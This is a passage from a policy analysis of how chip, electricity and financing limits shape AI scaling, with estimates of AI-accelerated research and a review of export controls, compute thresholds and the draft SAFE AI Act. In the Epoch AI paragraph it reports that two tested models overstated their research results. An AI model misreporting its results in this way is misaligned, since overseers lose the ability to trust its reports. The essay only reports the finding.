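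If the figure is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than 2x. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that because training compute contributes part of AI progress, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Experimental compute contributes about half of algorithmic progress, so labor has to speed up by the square of two to three times, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10x. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12x. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

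METR (2026) estimated in July that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that eight times the code yields 2.8 times the output. That is a large gain, but reaching 10x would require AI to help with other parts of research too.

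Many close observers had expected a smaller speed-up. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x, because engineering is only part of research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the whole of 2026.

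Growth in experimental compute is a simpler explanation for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. After accounting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. The essay uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If software progress doubles while experimental compute stays on its old path, labor must have sped up 3.5x. If the company also has twice as much experimental compute as it otherwise would, labor needs to have sped up only 2x.

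METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experimental compute is a separate input and is central to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model. If Tadepalli is right, their model is partly right about Anthropic too, and slower growth in chips would remove much of the acceleration.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly sped it up end to end. Google had more chips than Anthropic, so a lack of compute probably doesn't explain the difference. Its models may have been less useful for research, or its researchers may have used them less. According to The News International, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on November 29 that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October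 report unless things changed quickly, and an interview is weaker evidence than a published assessment.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models have good research ideas of their own. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars of compute for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

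The results fit together if AI in 2026 is very good at writing code and running experiments but still poor at deciding which experiments to run. In the AI Futures model, a chip shortage would hold research back at that stage. But one test with two models is weak evidence, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at choosing experiments than the public ones.

The METR estimate still suggests that the time-horizon model exaggerates the delay. If Anthropic's pace of progress before October 2025 is defined as 1, the time-horizon model would cut it to 0.5 if compute growth halved. AI's help adds about 0.7 if METR's 80% is right, and less than 0.45 if Tadepalli is right. The pace after the slowdown would be somewhere between 0.7 and 1.2, depending on which estimate is right and whether AI's help adds to the rest of progress or multiplies it. This assumes that AI's help stays at its October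 2026 level and doesn't depend on growing numbers of chips.

Time horizons may soon be too crude to settle the question. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks cost more to write, and METR has to pay skilled people to complete them for comparison.

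### A compute limit before or after automation

Before AI can do most AI research, progress depends on how fast compute grows over many years. Over five years, a developer whose compute grows 4x a year ends up with 32 times as much as one that starts with the same amount and grows 2x a year. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would therefore substantially delay an automation milestone that would otherwise arrive in 2032, but would not delay one that arrives in 2027.

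Once AI does the research, progress that would otherwise take years may take months, and the growth rate of compute matters much less. After one year, the faster-growing developer has only twice as much compute as the slower one. The number of chips a developer has when automation arrives matters more, because it determines how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do.

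A modified version of the AI Futures model gives a sense of how much. It compares a developer whose compute is frozen when takeoff begins with one whose compute is first cut tenfold and then frozen. The second developer takes about six times as long to reach the same level of ability, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The approximate formula is

**Slowdown = (m × k^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))**

where k is the cut in compute, m is the resulting cut in research effort, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort rises with the square root of compute, a tenfold cut reduces it 3.2x. With β equal to 1, the slowdown is then the square root of 32, or 5.6. Halving compute instead of cutting it tenfold slows progress only 1.7x.

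The slowdown is larger than the cut in research effort because better algorithms don't improve training that has already happened. A developer with a tenth of the chips has to make up for its smaller training runs with better algorithms, and has to find those algorithms with fewer experiments. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose extremely quickly, better algorithms could make up for almost none of the missing compute, and the slowdown would approach tenfold.

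The estimate depends on how much research speeds up with more compute, a figure that comes from a poll of AI researchers. It also treats training as one continuous run, and a developer that had to start a new model from scratch would lose more time. A similar cut two years before coding is automated slows progress about 5x, almost as much as a cut after automation.

A late automation date may also make takeoff faster. Kokotajlo suggests that if AI reaches the threshold only after many more years of chip-building, it will have a huge stock of compute to use at once. Slower compute growth would then delay automation, but the faster takeoff would offset some of that delay. Eli Lifland, another of the model's creators, expects automated research to speed up chip design and manufacturing as well. But factories take much longer to build than software, so this would probably help only if takeoff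 lasted more than about a year.

It is unclear whether automation or the slowdown in compute growth will come first. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding was 2030 and Lifland's was the middle of 2032, both after the expected slowdown. In November 2026, Mowshowitz quoted the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. If Todd is right, the slowdown would come too late to delay automation and would affect only what automated researchers could do with the chips they had. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right, the shortage of chips would delay automation, perhaps by years.

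## What the binding limit means for governing AI

Governments can act on the chips, electricity and money that set the pace of scaling. A measure slows the leading developers only if it tightens the binding limit or creates a new one. The company in the earlier example has money for 3 million chips, suppliers who can deliver 2 million, and electricity for 1.5 million. The table shows how many chips it would run under four possible measures.

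| Measure | Chips it can pay for | Chips it can get | Chips it can power | Chips it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| A tax adds 25% to the cost of compute | 2.4 million | 2.0 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| An export rule cuts deliveries by 20% | 3.0 million | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| A moratorium stops a third of its building | 3.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
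| A law caps the company at 1.2 million chips | 3.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |

The principle has exceptions. A tax that changes nothing this year may lead a memory maker not to start a factory due in 2030. Different companies also face different limits at the same time. In October 2026, the largest developers couldn't get enough chips, while the cloud company CoreWeave's main problem was the price of credit. Some rules also slow development without affecting compute. A law requiring people to review each step of AI-run research, for example, would slow that research however many chips the company had.

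### When chips are the limit

Governments can enforce rules on chips because so few companies make them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each export-controlled nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. If TSMC or the three makers of high-bandwidth memory refuse a buyer, the buyer has almost no other supplier. Regulators have only a few exporters to watch, and each would lose far more by breaking the rules than it could earn from a forbidden sale.

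Enforcement gets harder after the sale because chips pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies, and a customer can use them from another country without owning them.

#### Who gets the chips

In a shortage, a rule that shuts out one group of buyers mostly moves chips to other buyers. Suppose factories can make 100 chips, Chinese companies want 10 and everyone else wants 120. If a government bans sales to China, the factories still sell all 100, perhaps at a slightly lower price. If everyone else wanted only 95, the ban would leave 5 chips unsold, and manufacturers would probably make fewer the next year. Export controls can therefore reduce world chip output when buyers' money is the limit, but have little effect on it during a shortage.

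In a small example from November 2026, overseas customers gave up capacity because of new US export rules, and the chips went back on the rental market.

The chips that sales controls keep out of China add little to the leading companies' compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic had received every AI chip that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, they would have had 28% more compute, which is about two months' progress at 4x growth a year. Chinese companies would have had no AI chips left. The controls therefore affect who leads much more than how fast the frontier moves, and if anything they speed the frontier up slightly.

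#### Current US rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January and replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any US customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users. China can receive at most half as many units of a product as US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export.

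These conditions are clearly meant for a shortage. But the capacity condition covers foundries, which make processors, and the scarce part in 2026 was memory. An H200 carries about half as much memory as Nvidia's newer B300, so two H200s sold to China use roughly the memory of one B300. The condition on delayed orders ought to cover this, if BIS can tell which sale caused which delay.

Legal sales were small in any case. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, that is about 90,000 chips, while the world was adding roughly 6 million H100-equivalents a quarter.

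The newest rule deals with chips that Chinese companies use abroad. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign data centers. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) describes the November rule meant to stop this:

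- A data center abroad that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a US license within 90 days or face export restrictions.
- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China.
- Systems that serve online retailers and social media companies are exempt from the license requirement.

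The last point could be hard to police. Alibaba runs online shops and also trains the Qwen models, so BIS would need to know what each group of chips is used for.

#### Smuggling and Chinese production

Public evidence on smuggling consists mostly of individual cases. The most prominent in late 2026 is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and is under scrutiny for possibly diverting some to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to put it on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department didn't. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, on whether he had really counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed.

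Much of the leakage may have been legal. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a Biden-era licensing rule in early 2025 and didn't replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used. For scale, $5 billion would buy about 190,000 H100s, which is about 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 but nearly a quarter of what Chinese companies owned.

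China's own factories, whose output Dylan Patel expects to grow much faster from 2028, are the main long-term threat to the controls. Controls on chipmaking machines can delay this growth. They can also reduce the world's total supply as well as China's share, because no other country gains the output of a factory that China can't equip. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that factories must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted, and that the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise.

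Sales bans force Chinese developers to buy chips from Chinese suppliers instead of Nvidia, and that money helps the suppliers improve. This is the best reason to take seriously Nvidia's long-standing argument for selling to China. In 2026, however, Chinese chip makers already had plenty of demand, so extra orders would probably have helped them less than better chipmaking machines.

### When electricity is the limit

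Electricity could become the limit on the industry's growth around 2028. Local and state governments would then have a lot of influence, because they issue many of the permits for data centers, gas engines and power lines. Air-pollution permits matter more as companies move off the grid. A campus that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for a utility, but its neighbors can still sue, as happened to xAI in Memphis.

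A moratorium in one place mostly moves construction elsewhere. While Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

Suppose companies plan to build 20 GW of data centers in the United States in one year, and a state that was going to host 2 GW bans new ones. If 1.6 GW moves to other states and arrives a year late, the country falls 2 GW, or 10%, short of that year's target, but is only 0.4 GW behind a year later.

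Even under a nationwide limit, American developers could still build abroad. The November export rule doesn't require licenses for US companies that operate data centers in the five listed countries. A developer that couldn't get power in Virginia could send its chips to Malaysia or Brazil and use them from California, though the move would take time and the host country might have its own power shortage.

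Grid rules can tighten the limit by making data centers wait behind other customers, or loosen it by letting them connect early on the condition that they cut their power use at peak times. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new sites to be able to reduce their use in grid emergencies. The law protects other customers, but it may also make the grid operator more willing to accept new data centers.

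Power limits on individual sites would do little to restrict the largest training runs, because developers can link several sites or use fewer chips for longer. To limit such a run through electricity, a government would have to restrict the developer's total power use, including at rented sites.

### When money is the limit

Forecasts for 2027 suggest that spending may grow slightly too slowly to buy all the chips that factories make. If so, anything that makes compute more expensive would reduce how much of it developers use. But a tax at a constant rate reduces the amount of compute once and then leaves its growth rate alone:

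**Delay in years = ln(1 + tax rate) ÷ ln(yearly growth of compute)**

A 20% tax delays a developer by about three months if its compute would otherwise double every year, and by about five months if its compute would grow 1.5x a year. To keep slowing the developer down, the government would have to keep raising the tax. The formula also holds only if the developer pays the whole tax. In a chip shortage, factories sell the same number of chips with or without the tax, so chip makers would probably have to lower their prices, and the tax would cost them money without causing any delay.

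#### Liability and lending

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose claims and insurance cost a developer 5% of its revenue, and it takes all of that from its compute budget. At Anthropic's recent rate of 58 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, the budget would shrink by 9%, which is less than two months of growth at 2x a year. The effect would be larger if insurers refused to cover the worst cases. One very large claim could then bankrupt the company, and lenders would charge more for that risk or refuse to lend.

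Lending rules have a modest effect on the cost of equipment through the interest rate. If equipment lasts five years, $100 of capex costs about $26 in the first year when financed at 5.75%, the rate lenders charged on the Anthropic chip deal with Broadcom's guarantee. At 8.5%, the rate without the guarantee, it costs $28.50, or 11% more. At 15%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October, it costs $35.

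A rule that stopped banks from lending to some borrowers at all would matter more. Large cloud companies could still sell bonds, but smaller suppliers couldn't always do so. Some of Anthropic's contracts depend on whether those suppliers can finance their sites.

#### Disclosure and subsidy

Disclosure gives governments an early warning, though it doesn't directly slow developers down. Outsiders can estimate a minimum for Anthropic's future compute spending only because the company had to publish its commitments when it sold shares to the public. OpenAI has published nothing comparable. If all large developers had to report their commitments, with dates and conditions, officials could estimate each one's computing capacity a year or two ahead. Lenders could also see how many suppliers depend on the same few customers.

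Whether public subsidies speed up AI scaling depends on who gets them. During a shortage, subsidizing chip buyers mostly raises prices, whereas subsidizing memory factories adds supply three to five years later. Governments that subsidize memory factories in 2026 are therefore helping to determine how fast compute can grow around 2030.

#### Cutting a developer's income

Governments can also stop a developer from selling its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigners, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

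A long ban of this kind would leave the developer with less money for chips. At first, though, it could speed up training, because the chips that had been serving customers would be free for research. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, could have the same side effect if approvals took months.

#### If investment falls

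A sharp fall in investment would slow the growth of compute more than any tax under discussion, but it could also damage safety work. Safety research earns little revenue, and Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary. A developer short of cash could cut its safety staff or release a model before testing it properly. But safety teams cost far less than chips, so a developer might cancel a large training run first. There is little evidence about which is more likely.

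Competition would probably shrink. Google, Amazon and Meta have other businesses to support them, while Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most frontier AI companies have debt-to-income ratios that few other industries would tolerate. A government would find it easier to supervise three or four surviving developers than ten, but each would have more political influence.

The chips would also still be usable if a cloud company went bankrupt. Its creditors would sell or rent out the hardware cheaply, and more companies could then afford a large training run, including some with no safety staff.

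### Direct limits on training

A law can also target training itself, whatever the binding limit is. Most existing laws use compute thresholds, which trigger extra duties such as testing and reporting but don't cap training. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did the Biden-era export rule that BIS rescinded in November. The main advantage of thresholds, as Belfield points out, is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

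#### How many models cross a threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1x a year and that 30–40% of it goes to training released models. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute.

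| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | – | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

A regulator that planned for a handful of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have dozens to deal with by 2028, because many companies can afford to train one. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35 million H100-hours, which cost $95 million at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs less than $10 million.

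The forecast has errors in both directions. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. They also didn't count companies that modify someone else's model, though these companies may have duties under the EU law. But they included some models from countries where the EU and US rules don't apply. Slower growth in compute would also mean reaching each count later, so fixed thresholds would stay selective for longer.

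A relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest run, keeps the number of covered models steady and limits the work for regulators. But regulators have to know the size of the largest run, and developers of the most capable models have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use. The threshold also rises as runs get bigger, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If algorithms improve 3.5x a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today could be matched with about 8×10²⁴ two years later. Both a rising threshold and one fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the later model.

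#### Hidden and divided compute

Developers can stay below a compute threshold by dividing up the work. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer uses 9×10²⁵ to train a model on text and another 9×10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total is nearly twice as high. SB 53 deals with this by adding the compute from later training to that of the original run. A harder case is a developer that trains a very large model for its own use, then trains a smaller one on the large model's answers and sells only the smaller one. Customers get much of the large model's ability, but the compute used to train it isn't counted in the smaller model's total.

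A developer can also spread a run across data centers and cloud companies, so that no single supplier sees all of it. A lapsed 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have set a threshold for data-center capacity instead, counting networked machines together. Belfield suggests usage reports from the largest data centers. Under another proposal, auditors would send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answered late might be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

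#### Limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act

The strongest proposal in the US Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act, goes beyond thresholds. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, hold developers to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models." CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

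A cap on inputs would create a new binding limit, but its effect would depend on which inputs it covered. Suppose CAISI let a developer's largest run double each year while the developer's compute tripled. If that run started at 10% of the developer's compute, it would use about 4% after two years. The developer could use the rest for experiments, which help researchers find better algorithms. A cap that covered only the largest run could therefore slow training while speeding up algorithmic progress.

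A limit on capabilities would avoid that problem, but regulators would have to measure capability growth accurately. When METR studied Anthropic's progress, reasonable analyses of the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. If the law allowed 1.5 times, the developer and the regulator could each defend a figure that supported their side.

Developers in other countries could also keep growing. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about twice as much compute as all Chinese companies together owned. If OpenAI's compute had then stopped growing while China's grew as fast as the world's, Chinese companies would together have caught up within a year, though no single one would have. Limits on American developers therefore depend on export controls or an international agreement. Belfield proposes an agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if they regulated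 frontier AI to a shared standard. Countries would join to get chips, and that access would be most valuable while chips were scarce.

### Using shortages as time to prepare

If a shortage slows AI development, governments get time to hire experts, write safety tests and set up inspections. A shortage also affects every country, so no government has to worry that its rivals will avoid it. Rapid growth in chip output, however, helps with some of this work. If world compute keeps growing 2.6x a year, a registry that recorded only chips made after 2026 would cover about 85% of the world's compute by the end of 2028.

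The chip shortage of 2026 didn't slow the leading developers much, because they took a larger share of the world's chips while smaller companies had to wait. Officials who assumed otherwise would have overestimated how much time they had.

It also matters what builds up while a limit holds:

| Limit | What builds up | What happens when the limit eases |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Orders, cash and sites | Compute grows only as fast as factories can deliver |
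| Electricity | Chips with no power | Companies can switch on the stored chips within months |
| Money | Unused factory capacity and cheap older chips | Manufacturers can raise output within a few quarters |
| A legal cap on training runs | Chips in use for other work | The largest run can jump almost immediately |

A legal cap carries the greatest risk of a sudden jump. Suppose a government freezes the size of training runs for two years while a developer's compute grows 2.5x a year. When the freeze ends, the developer can do a run 6.25 times as large. If its algorithms also improved 3.5x a year, the new model would be trained with the equivalent of about 77 times the earlier compute. Developers would skip the models in between, which might have given some warning of new dangers.

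The jump wouldn't take the developer past where it would have been without the freeze, so the two years are still a real delay. Whether the delay is worth the sudden step depends on how well governments use the time. A government could instead lift the cap gradually. If the permitted size grew 5x a year while compute kept growing 2.5x, the developer would take about two and a half years to catch up.

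Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. A shortage eases this a little by leaving more time to gather evidence, but that time may run out before the laws take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could use emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost at once. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, CAISI could start limiting growth around the end of 2028, when the new memory factories should already be producing.
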